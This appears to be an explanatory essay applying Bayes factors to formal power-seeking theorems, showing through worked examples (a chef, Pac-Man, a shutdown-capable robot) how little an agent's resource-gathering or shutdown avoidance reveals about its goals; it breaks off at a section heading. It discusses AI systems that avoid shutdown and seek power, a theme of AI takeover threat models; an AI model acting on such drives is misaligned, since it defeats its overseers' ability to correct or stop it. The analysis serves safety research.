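# How much an agent's power-seeking reveals about its goals: Bayes factors from formal instrumental convergence results

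## How observed behaviour changes beliefs about an agent's goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different terminal goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as resources or survival. A terminal goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. Writers on AI risk have mostly used the thesis to predict behaviour. They do not know what a very capable AI system would want, but they argue that it would probably gather resources and avoid shutdown, because those steps help with nearly any goal. More recently, researchers have proved versions of this claim in simplified mathematical environments.

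The thesis also affects what an observer can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour. If nearly every goal would lead an agent to gather resources in the same way, seeing it do so does little to tell those goals apart. Given an environment, a list of possible goals and a probability for each, an observer can calculate exactly how much the behaviour should change those probabilities. No published paper appears to have done this for the environments in the theorems, so the figures below that carry no author's name are original calculations based on definitions in the cited papers.

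### A chef as a decision process

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, a study of how people read one another's goals, offer the head chef of a restaurant as an everyday case. The state is whatever matters about the kitchen at a given moment: the staff on hand, the ingredients, the free burners. The chef chooses among actions, such as sending a line cook to the storeroom. A table of probabilities gives the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action, since cooks can be slow and sauces can split. ("Markov" means that these chances depend on the present state and action alone, and not on how the kitchen got there.)

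The model also has a reward function, which gives each state a number and represents the agent's terminal goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, so a reward n steps away is worth γ^n times the same reward now. An optimal policy has the largest expected total of discounted reward. The chef serves whatever is already on the counter if γ is near 0, but a trip to the storeroom can be worth the delay if γ is near 1.

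Baker and colleagues remark in passing that sending a line cook for two raw eggs helps a chef make either a frittata or a soufflé. This is a small example of instrumental convergence. An observer who sees only the request for eggs has to infer which dish the chef is planning from an action that helps with both.

### Two statements of the thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the thesis its first well-known form. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a chess robot. In a 2008 talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that a robot that is turned off plays no more chess, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by the robot's own values. He also listed a drive to acquire resources,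 because more space, time, free energy and matter allow an agent to do better at almost all goals. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the shutdown argument to one conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, you should try to stay on.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the claim more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it. As exceptions, he noted that an agent may find extra resources not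 worth the effort if it lacks technology for easily turning raw matter into something useful, or if equally powerful rivals have already claimed them.

Bostrom presented instrumental convergence as one of three ways to predict a superintelligent agent's behaviour. The other two rely on knowing its designers' intentions or knowing the human mind it was copied from. Convergence works even for an observer who knows virtually nothing about the agent's final goals. But if an observer can predict a behaviour without knowing the goal, the observer learns little about the goal from seeing it.

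Neither statement is precise enough yet to calculate with. "A wide range" is not a probability, and an action can raise the chances of achieving a goal without being the best thing to do. A second oven would help the chef with almost any menu, but the chef may reasonably not buy one. Sharadin makes a related objection to Bostrom in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Inferring a goal from behaviour requires the stronger reading, on which the goal actually leads the agent to act. Turner (2022) adopts this reading in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes that most objectives are *best* optimised by gaining power and resources.

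### Bayes' rule over reward functions

Write R for a reward function and b for the behaviour. The prior, Pr(R), is the probability the observer gives to R before seeing anything. The likelihood, Pr(b | R), is the probability of the behaviour if the agent has that goal. Bayes' rule turns these into the posterior, the probability of R after the observation:

Pr(R | b) = Pr(b | R) × Pr(R) / q

Here q is the prior probability of the behaviour, the average of its likelihoods under all the goals, weighted by each goal's prior. All the observer's prior beliefs about the agent enter through Pr(R) and q.

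It is often simpler to compare two hypotheses and ignore the rest. The Bayes factor is the likelihood of the observed behaviour under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under the other. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), the standard statistical review of the subject, gives the rule "posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds". If an observer starts at odds of 1 to 4 and the Bayes factor is 8, she ends at 2 to 1. Two observers who agree on the Bayes factor can still reach different conclusions because they started with different odds.

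Bayes factors from successive pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms are convenient because they add. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the factor the "weight of evidence". In base 2 its unit is the bit, so a factor of 2 is one bit and a factor of 8 is three bits.

Kass and Raftery also describe Bayes factors in words, using a scale adapted from one by Harold Jeffreys. The first and third columns of the table are theirs. The second and fourth are conversions, and the fourth uses a result from the next few paragraphs.

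| Bayes factor | Bits | Kass and Raftery's description | Prior probability q for which 1/q lies in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 1.6 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 33% to 100% |
| 3 to 20 | 1.6 to 4.3 | Positive | 5% to 33% |
| 20 to 150 | 4.3 to 7.2 | Strong | 0.67% to 5% |
| Over 150 | Over 7.2 | Very strong | Below 0.67% |

Kass and Raftery insist that these are rough descriptions of scientific custom, and context can shift them. For example, they cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should bring the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1 before a court treats it as conclusive.

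### What an optimal agent gives away

Suppose the agent is optimal and no goal leaves it indifferent between the available actions. Each goal then makes the observed action either certain or impossible, so the likelihood is 1 or 0. Goals that make the action impossible fall to probability zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every other goal by 1/q, where q is the prior probability of the observed action.

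If a chef is equally likely to make any of ten dishes, and eight of them need eggs, then q = 0.8. When the chef sends for eggs, the probability of each eggless dish falls to zero, and the probability of each of the other eight rises from 10% to 12.5%, a factor of 1.25, or 0.32 bits. The observer still has no evidence about which of those eight the chef is making.

If a generic goal, meaning one drawn at random from the observer's prior, produces the behaviour with probability q, then a goal with likelihood L gains a factor of L/q against it. Since L cannot exceed 1, the largest possible factor is 1/q. This limit also applies to the hypothesis that the agent loves eggs for their own sake or, in the case people worry about, that it loves power for its own sake. Such a goal makes the behaviour certain, as does every other surviving goal, so they all gain the same factor of 1/q.

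If goals with more than half of the prior probability lead to a behaviour, q is above 0.5 and the largest possible Bayes factor is below 2, which is "not worth more than a bare mention" on Kass and Raftery's scale. A behaviour can be strong evidence for a particular goal only if goals with at most a twentieth of the prior probability lead to it, and such a behaviour would not be called convergent.

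An agent that passes up an opportunity most agents would take reveals much more about its goals than one that takes it. If the chef had not sent for eggs, the probability of each of the two eggless dishes would have risen from 10% to 50%, a factor of 5, or 2.3 bits. But the observer expects such refusals to be rare. Weighting each outcome by its probability, the observer expects to gain 0.72 bits from the chef's choice. The expected gain from a single yes-or-no choice by an optimal agent can never exceed one bit.

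Repetition does not help much either. If the chef sends for eggs again, and all eight dishes would have required the second trip, the second observation carries a factor of exactly 1. If the chef then sends for butter, which six of the eight dishes need, each of those six has a probability of one in six, for a total factor of 1.67. The butter has added 0.42 bits. When the chef then greases a soufflé mould, only one dish remains, and this step adds 2.6 bits, about three and a half times as much as the eggs and butter together. Observations are informative when different goals require different actions, and agents usually gather resources before that point.

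### Optimality probability

The quantity q is known in the literature on instrumental convergence as optimality probability. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from an environment with states, actions and transition probabilities but no reward function. They put a probability distribution over the reward functions an agent might have, and describe it as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". An action's optimality probability is the probability, under this distribution, that the action is optimal. They also define POWER, a measure of how much power a state gives an agent, as the average value an optimal agent can obtain from the state across reward functions. Turner and colleagues use optimality probability to study what optimal agents tend to do. Its reciprocal, 1/q, is the upper limit on how much an observer can learn about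 an agent's goal by watching it take the action.

Two details of the definition matter for anyone who wants to use it this way.

One difficulty is ties between actions. Turner and colleagues count an action as optimal for a goal if *some* optimal policy takes it, so a goal that leaves the agent indifferent counts in favour of every option. In their worked example, the agent leaves a starting state that it can never revisit. A reward function that gives reward only in the starting state is indifferent to everything afterwards, so it adds to the optimality probability of both going left and going right. The two probabilities can then add up to more than 1, but the likelihoods of mutually exclusive actions cannot. An observer therefore has to assume how an indifferent agent would choose. If it chooses between two actions with equal probability, the likelihood of each is one half, and q is below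 the optimality probability. The difficulty disappears where ties have probability zero, as they typically do when rewards vary continuously and the options lead to different states.

The other is the word "most", which in the paper's theorems refers to a count of reward functions. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting which states get which rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with the right symmetries, the power-seeking action is optimal for at least as many reward functions in every orbit as the alternative is. They note that this count treats all members of an orbit equally, although a designer may be much more likely to specify some than others. The count translates directly into a comparison of probabilities only under a symmetric prior, which gives every permutation the same probability. Under any other prior, the observer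 has to compute q from that prior, and q may be small even where the theorem holds.

The discount rate also changes q. Turner and colleagues observe that when γ is 0 and rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, going left and going right in their example are equally likely to be optimal, however many more options lie to the right. An agent that cares only about the next step gains nothing from having more options later, so its choice of the side with more options is less predictable and therefore a little more informative.

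### Which hypotheses to compare

People who say that power-seeking "reveals little about an agent's goals" may be making any of three comparisons, which have different Bayes factors.

For an optimal agent without ties, the Bayes factor between two goals is 1 if both call for the behaviour, so the eggs do not favour the frittata over the soufflé. If only one goal calls for it, the factor in that goal's favour is infinite, so the eggs rule out the green salad but not the frittata. Neither q nor the rest of the menu affects these factors.

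**One goal against everything else in the prior.** If the goal has prior probability p and makes the behaviour certain, the Bayes factor is (1 − p)/(q − p), where q is the behaviour's average probability over all goals in the prior. For the frittata that is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 7. The factor is slightly more than 1/q because the goal is now compared with an average that excludes it. The difference is negligible when there are thousands of possible goals and no single one has much of the prior. It matters when the observer already gives the goal a large share. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.8, for example, the factor is 1.67, while 1/q is 1.25.

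**One class of goals against another class.** The likelihood of each class is the average of its members' likelihoods, weighted by their probabilities within the class. Kass and Raftery stress that a hypothesis with many versions gets this average, not the likelihood of its best-fitting version. If the menu has four desserts, all with eggs, and six savoury dishes, four of them with eggs, then the eggs favour dessert over savoury by a factor of 1 / (4/6) = 1.5.

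Behaviour that most goals would produce can still be strong evidence about which class of goals an agent has, and that is usually the comparison that matters in practice. Suppose an observer gives even odds to two classes, goals the designers intended and goals they would regret. Every regrettable goal leads the agent to gather resources, and so does one in ten of the intended goals. The prior probability of the behaviour, q, is then 0.55, so observing it can't raise the probability of any single goal by more than a factor of 1.82. Yet the Bayes factor between the classes is 10, and the probability that the agent has a regrettable goal rises from 50% to 91%.

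The number 1/q limits how many times larger the *probability* of any goal or class can become, and a rise from 50% to 91% is consistent with that limit because 91% is 1.82 times 50%. It doesn't limit the odds. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing about which goal an agent has and still learn that it probably lacks the kind she hoped for. She needs the average within each class she cares about as well as the average over all goals, and for that she has to defend a prior over the goals that designers would actually produce.

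### Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

For about twenty years, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers have used Bayes' rule to infer agents' goals from their actions, though not to study instrumental convergence.

Baker and colleagues use the term inverse planning for inferring an agent's goal from its actions, the reverse of choosing actions to reach a goal. To test whether people infer goals this way, they showed participants animations of an agent moving through simple mazes towards one of several objects, and compared the participants' guesses with their model's. In the model, the agent is penalised for every step, and for standing still, until it arrives, so a rational agent takes a short route. A step that shortens the routes to two objects equally doesn't help distinguish between them, while a step off the short route to one object is evidence against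 that object being the goal. They found good quantitative agreement between the model and the human judgments in these mazes. They acknowledge that the inverse problem is ill-posed and that solving it takes strong prior knowledge of which goals agents are likely to have.

The version closest to the needs of an observer of power-seeking comes from Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour. Earlier work had looked for a single answer; Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour rarely contains enough information for one, and computed a whole posterior distribution instead. Their likelihood for taking action a in state s is proportional to

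exp(α × Q(s, a, R))

where Q is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and behaving optimally ever after, and α expresses confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. Many later authors write β for this number, the rationality parameter. At zero the agent picks at random; as it goes to infinity the likelihoods become the 0s and 1s of the optimal agent. In between, an agent makes mistakes, and it makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones.

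Their example of why a distribution over reward functions is needed is also a case of instrumental convergence. In a process with four states, the agent's policy keeps bringing it back to one state, s1, from which it may stay put or move by chance to s2 or s3. The agent may value s1 itself, or it may value s2 or s3 and return to s1 only because s1 leads there. All three kinds of reward function explain the policy. An observer of power-seeking likewise wants to know whether the agent values the thing it keeps reaching for or something else which that thing makes reachable.

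Ramachandran and Amir also suggest priors for different settings. When nothing else is known, they suggest independent, identically distributed rewards, which give a symmetric prior. For planning problems, where a few states are goals and the rest are worth little, they propose a distribution with peaks at the high and low ends. For adventure games, where an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon, they use a prior that correlates the rewards of neighbouring states. This last prior is not symmetric, because shuffling the rewards would break up the neighbourhoods, so counting the members of an orbit does not give q.

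All of this depends on an assumed link between goals and behaviour. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists the three that most algorithms use: optimality, the noisy rule just described (also known as Boltzmann rationality), and a related rule called causal entropy maximisation. All three in effect assume that the agent is optimal apart from some noise, which is usually wrong to some degree for real people. If the observer's model of how goals produce actions is wrong, so is every likelihood in the Bayes factor.

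### Goals that no behaviour can separate

A single trip to the storeroom is weak evidence about an agent's goal, and longer observation often doesn't settle the question. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that the set is usually large, a problem they called degeneracy. The set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal for it. To choose from the set, they picked the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but it isn't evidence about the goal, because a perfectly optimal agent would take the same actions if its goal had a narrow margin.

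Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between whole courses of action. For each kind, they grouped reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. The Bayes factor between two goals in the same group is always 1, so even unlimited data of that kind would leave an observer's prior odds between them unchanged.

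Some of the groups are dull. Doubling every reward changes nothing an optimal agent does. Another transformation, potential shaping, is much more awkward for anyone asking whether an agent wants resources for their own sake. Choose any function Φ of the state, for instance the amount of resources the agent holds, and let s be the state before a step and s′ the state after it. Replace the reward R for the step by

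R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The new reward function pays the agent for entering a state rich in resources and charges it in the following step. Over a whole course of action, with discounting, each payment cancels the next charge, and all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot alter. So the two reward functions rank all courses of action from that state identically. One of them mentions resources at every step and the other need not mention them at all, and no choice an optimal agent makes at that discount rate will distinguish them. (Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states and not to steps between states, which leaves little room for this particular ambiguity in their theorems.)

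Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about an agent's goal does no harm if every goal consistent with the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. For example, to predict whether an agent will hand its resources back on request, an observer only needs to distinguish the goals that would lead it to do so from those that would not. Two reward functions related by potential shaping always fall in the same group, leaving ties aside. Ambiguity from instrumental convergence can do more harm, because the goals consistent with the observation agree about gathering resources but may disagree completely about what to do with them.

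Either kind of ambiguity can shrink when circumstances change. The formula for potential shaping contains γ, so two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour at one discount rate can lead to different behaviour at another. For agents that add a particular kind of randomness to their choices, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that observing behaviour under two different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, can remove the ambiguity that a single environment leaves. Similarly, if the eggs and butter are already on the counter when the chef's shift begins, the first trip to the storeroom will be for something that fewer dishes have in common, so it will reveal more about what the chef is making.

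## Pac-Man avoiding a ghost

The smallest example in the literature on power-seeking theorems has three outcomes, so we can work out every Bayes factor by hand. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) takes it from the video game Pac-Man. At a fork, Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he survives and can finish at either a cherry or an apple.

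Turner and Tadepalli ignore the game's usual score. Their reward function can assign any number, which they call a utility, to each of the three outcomes, and pellets along the way are worth nothing. Going right counts as power-seeking because it leaves Pac-Man two outcomes to choose from, while going left leaves him one.

Suppose the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, and the observer doesn't know which outcome has which reward. She gives each of the six possible assignments a prior probability of 1/6. Pac-Man plays optimally, so he heads for the outcome worth 10. The table's first four columns restate Turner and Tadepalli's example, and the last two are original calculations.

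| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Optimal move | Probability after he goes right | Probability after he goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right | 1/4 | 0 |

Four of the six reward functions make survival optimal, so q, the prior probability of going right, is 2/3. When Pac-Man goes right, the probability of each of those four rises from 1/6 to 1/4, a factor of 1.5, or 0.585 bits. This is the most that going right can favor any goal over a generic goal.

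The Bayes factor depends on the comparison, as it did for the chef. In the next table, a cherry-lover is a Pac-Man whose reward function assigns 10 to the cherry, and the other labels follow the same pattern.

| Comparison, after Pac-Man goes right | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Cherry-lover against apple-lover | 1 |
| Any goal that makes survival optimal against a generic goal | 1.5 |
| Cherry-lover against all other goals | 2 |
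| Death is the worst outcome against death is not the worst | 2 |
| Cherry-lover against ghost-lover | Unbounded |

The cherry-lover's probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the odds rise from 1:2 to 1:1, a factor of 2.

The comparison about death being the worst outcome is the closest this example comes to testing whether Pac-Man values survival for its own sake. His escape doesn't show that death is his worst outcome, because two of the four remaining reward functions give death a 5, ahead of one of the fruits. A Pac-Man who runs from the ghost to reach the cherry may still prefer the ghost to the apple, and the observer should assign that a probability of one half.

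Identifying one reward function out of six takes 2.585 bits. Pac-Man's right turn provides 0.585 bits, and eating the cherry afterwards would provide exactly 1 more. The remaining bit is whether he ranks the apple above the ghost. No optimal choice at this fork can reveal that, because an optimal Pac-Man acts only on his favourite outcome.

If Pac-Man had gone left, the observer would have gained 1.585 bits, and the probability that he was a ghost-lover would have risen from 1/3 to 1. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, she expects to gain 0.918 bits from watching him choose at the fork. That is close to the one-bit maximum for a yes-or-no choice, because with only three outcomes survival is not yet very predictable.

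### Retargetability

Any three different rewards, not just 10, 5 and 0, have an orbit of six permutations, and four of the six put the highest reward on a fruit. So q is 2/3 as long as the observer's prior is symmetric, even if she doesn't know how much more Pac-Man likes cherries than apples.

Turner and Tadepalli extend this count to larger environments, and to agents that don't maximise reward, using a property they call retargetability. They consider any decision procedure that takes a goal parameter, such as a reward function, and assigns each outcome a probability. Let A be one set of outcomes (here, death) and B another (the two fruits). A parameter favours A if, given that parameter, the procedure is more likely to choose an outcome in A than one in B.

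A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter favouring A into one favouring B. For the optimal Pac-Man, swapping the rewards of the ghost and the cherry turns every reward function that favours the ghost into one that favours the cherry. No permutation works in the other direction, because it would have to turn the four reward functions that favour survival into four different ones that favour death, and there are only two.

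A procedure is *multiply retargetable*, with n permutations, if those permutations meet three conditions in each orbit:

- Each permutation turns every parameter favouring A into one favouring B.
- The new parameter is still in the set of parameters under consideration.
- Two different permutations never give the same result, even when they start from different parameters favouring A.

Their Theorem 3.6 then states that every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters favouring B as favouring A. The proof is a counting argument, which Pac-Man's six reward functions illustrate. Rewards below are listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple.

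1. Collect the members of the orbit that favour death, and call their number d. Here they are (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), so d = 2.
2. Apply one of the permutations to all of them. Swapping ghost and cherry gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5). There are again d results, and all of them favour survival.
3. Do the same with every other permutation. Swapping ghost and apple gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10).
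4. No result turns up twice, so the orbit has at least n × d members that favour survival. Here that is 2 × 2 = 4.

Without the condition that the swaps' results never coincide, the ratio of survival-favouring to death-favouring parameters can fall below two to one. Turner and Tadepalli show this with an artificial decision rule whose parameters are the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. The rule favours death for (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1) and survival for the other three. Each swap turns every death-favouring parameter into a survival-favouring one, but both swaps produce the same three parameters, so the ratio is one to one. Under a symmetric prior, an agent that followed this rule exactly would survive with probability 1/2, and the largest possible factor for survival would be 2 instead of 1.5.

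In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the goal parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6 rather than a reward function. Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves him, and the five results are all different, so n is 5. If the observer thinks all six numbers equally likely, seeing him survive multiplies the probability of each remaining number by only 1.2.

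They also describe a "stubborn" Pac-Man who always chooses death, whatever his parameter. This procedure isn't retargetable, and his behaviour reveals nothing about the parameter either, since every value predicts it equally well. (The same is true of a Pac-Man who picks an outcome at random, although that procedure does count as retargetable.)

### From counting to Bayes factors

Theorem 3.6 gives a count of reward functions, which a symmetric prior converts into probabilities. The derivation here is original, but it uses Turner and Tadepalli's lemma that at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit favours either B or neither set.

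Take an optimal player and one orbit without ties, in which s reward functions favour survival and d favour death. Under a symmetric prior, survival's share of the orbit's probability is s/(s + d). The theorem guarantees that s is at least n × d, so this share is at least n/(n + 1). Every orbit obeys the same inequality, so it doesn't matter how much probability the observer gives to one orbit compared with another. Averaging over all of them gives

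q ≥ n/(n + 1), and therefore 1/q ≤ (n + 1)/n = 1 + 1/n

The second inequality caps the Bayes factor for any goal against a generic goal when the observer sees the agent survive. If she sees it die, each goal that makes death optimal gains a factor of at least n + 1.

| Permutations (n) | Probability of survival, at least | Factor if the agent survives, at most | Bits, at most | Factor if the agent dies, at least | Bits, at least |
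|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 1.5 | 0.585 | 3 | 1.585 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.333 | 0.415 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.111 | 0.152 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% | 1.000001 | 0.0000014 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

Turner and colleagues earlier proved theorems that cover only the row for n = 1. They asked whether a million suitable permutations would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. They also conjectured that if going right leads to 500 times as many options, right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli proved this conjecture for agents that maximise average reward. With n = 500, the largest possible factor is 1.002.

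The row for n = 999,999 corresponds to a remark in Turner and Tadepalli's appendix. They suggest, without proof, that in the full game, with its many possible endings, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. If this is about right, an observer with a symmetric prior who sees him dodge the first ghost learns essentially nothing about what he wants.

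Ties are easy to mishandle in this derivation. Under the lemma, a reward function that is indifferent between survival and death counts as agreeing with survival, but an indifferent Pac-Man may not survive. Suppose the rewards are 10, 10 and 0. This orbit has only three members, and survival is strictly best in just one of them, where both fruits are worth 10. If Pac-Man chooses the ghost whenever there is a tie, q falls to 1/3 and the largest possible factor rises to 3, twice the bound for n = 2. If he tosses a fair coin between tied outcomes, q is 2/3 again.

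Turner and colleagues state many of their results for orbits of whole priors, not of single reward functions. A prior with independent, identically distributed rewards is the same after any permutation, so its orbit has only one member. That orbit can establish only that survival is at least as probable as death, which puts q at 1/2 or more however large n is. To reach n/(n + 1), the observer has to apply the theorem to the individual reward functions inside the prior and then average.

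### Conservation of expected evidence

The table has small factors for survival and large ones for death, and this pattern isn't specific to Pac-Man. Before the observer looks, the average of the probabilities she might end up with must equal the probability she has now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, named this principle in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It is an old result in probability theory, and a reference entry of the same name on the forum LessWrong also lists it as the law of total expectation.

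For any hypothesis H about Pac-Man,

Pr(H) = q × Pr(H | right) + (1 − q) × Pr(H | left)

Subtracting Pr(H) from both sides and rearranging gives

q × (change in H if he goes right) = −(1 − q) × (change in H if he goes left)

So the two moves change the probability in opposite directions, by amounts inversely proportional to how likely each move is. In the three-outcome game, going right raises the probability that the agent is a cherry-lover by 1/6, and going left would lower it by 1/3. Going right is twice as likely, so the expected change is zero.

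In a version with nine kinds of fruit and one ghost, each is equally likely a priori to be Pac-Man's favourite. Nine permutations are available, one for each fruit, and q is 0.9. The probability that he likes cherries best starts at 10%. It rises to 11.1% if he goes right and falls to zero if he goes left, so the fall is nine times as large as the rise. The probability that he likes the ghost best also starts at 10%, but it falls to zero if he goes right and rises to 100% if he goes left.

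The essay illustrates the principle with witch trials. Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained in 1631 that accusers treated either fear or calm as proof of guilt. An observer of Pac-Man makes the same mistake if she would take either his escape or his death as a sign that he hates death. If she counts his escape as evidence that he hates death, she must count a turn towards the ghost as much stronger evidence against it, because she didn't expect that turn.

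Conservation of expected evidence also limits hypotheses that aren't about rewards, such as the hypothesis that a careless programmer built this Pac-Man. A probability can't fall below zero when he goes left, so a hypothesis with prior probability P can't rise above P/q when he goes right. Going right can't move any probability by more than (1 − q)/q in either direction, which is at most 1/n under the conditions of the bound. With n = 9, that is 11 percentage points.

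A jump like the earlier one from 50% to 91% therefore needs a low q. If q is 0.9, a probability of 50% can rise to at most 56%.

This also explains the unbounded factor in the comparison with the ghost-lover. Going right rules out a ghost-lover, however many fruits there are. But if the prior probability of a ghost-lover was one in a million, ruling it out adds only one millionth to the total probability of the other goals.

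### What the observer permutes

The bound depends on n, which depends on what the observer takes the agent's goal to be about. Turner and Tadepalli's longer example shows this. It uses Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The question is whether an agent will leave the first room, where the only item is a key.

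Suppose the reward can be any function of the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the agent has left the room than if it has stayed. Turner and Tadepalli prove that n is at least the ratio of these two numbers of screens, rounded down, so seeing the agent leave reveals almost nothing about its reward function. Suppose instead that the reward adds up a fixed weight for each item in the agent's final inventory. There are only four weights to permute, and they prove an n of 3. Under a symmetric prior on the weights, and again ignoring ties, the largest possible factor for leaving is 4/3.

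The bound is about 1 on one account of the goal and 1.33 on the other. The account with four weights is closer to how people specify rewards. Turner and Tadepalli say that typical reward functions over screens would look like "random noise" to a human. An observer who gives every screen its own reward gets a very large n, but her prior is then filled with goals that nobody would write down.

The contrast is starker at the opening move of the same game, where the agent has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If the observer thinks the agent cares about the actions themselves and has a symmetric prior over their five rewards, climbing down has a probability of 1/5 and seeing it carries a factor of 5. Turner and Tadepalli then suppose that every other opening move kills the agent. If the agent cares about outcomes, most reward functions now make climbing down optimal, so the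 largest possible factor is below 2. Both priors are symmetric and the observed move is the same, but the factors differ because the observer thinks the agent wants to climb ladders in the first case and wants something it can only get by staying alive in the second.

The Bayes factor also depends on the agent's ability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015 that scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in published tests. They infer that it never reached the first key, so changing the weights on the items would not have changed what it learned. If DQN stays in the first room, the Bayes factor between any two sets of weights is therefore 1. They expect better explorers, such as the later algorithm Go-Explore, to be much more retargetable. An agent that always found its best final inventory would rarely stay in the room, so staying would give a factor of at least 4 in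 favour of any weights that called for it.

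## A robot choosing between two rooms and shutdown

At Pac-Man's fork, every route ends in an outcome he can't leave. Turner and colleagues explain their theorems with a slightly richer environment, where the agent can keep moving after its first choice and one option is permanent shutdown. This environment is still small enough for an observer to calculate the exact probability of each first move.

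Picture the agent as a robot at a starting point with three actions.

- Going left takes it through a doorway to either of two places, L1 and L2. It can stay at L1 as long as it likes, or step across to L2. It can't stay at L2, where the only move is back to L1.
- Going right takes it through another doorway to R1 or R2. It can stay at either place or move between them.
- Shutting down takes it straight to a state called Off, which it can never leave.

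The robot can't return to the start or to a doorway. It can stay forever in four states, called self-loop states: L1, R1, R2 and Off. The two rooms differ only in that the robot can stay at R2 but not at L2.

### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, which records how much time the policy spends in each state. A visit t steps from now counts as γ^t:

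f(γ) = Σ γ^t × (probability of being in each state at step t), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of each state's total times its reward. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the robot starts at L1. Staying there gives L1 a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Alternating between L1 and L2 gives L1 a total of 4/3 and L2 a total of 2/3, so alternating is better than staying exactly when L2 has the higher reward.

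The agent's options at a state s are the visit distributions available from it, and F(s) is the set of these. Off has one option and L1 has two. R1 has three: stay, alternate with R2, or move to R2 and stay. Alternating is never the single best plan, because the robot does at least as well by staying in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated, and write F_nd(s) for the set of options that are not dominated.

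POWER measures how useful these options are across many goals. If V*(s, γ) is the largest value the agent can obtain from s, then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the prior on reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

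Suppose each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues then obtain these values:

| State | POWER | POWER when γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L1 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 7/12 |
| R1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The average of one uniform draw is 1/2, and the average of the larger of two is 2/3. L1 has less POWER than R1 because the robot can collect L2's reward only every other step.

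An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with at least as much POWER. For a robot with γ = 1, the right doorway has a POWER of 2/3 and the left doorway 7/12, so going right seeks the most POWER and shutting down the least. This ranking depends on the prior. Turner and colleagues point out that if the observer is certain that only Off has any reward, Off has the highest POWER. So an observer who calls an action "power-seeking" in this sense already relies on beliefs about the robot's possible goals.

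### How swapping states proves the theorems

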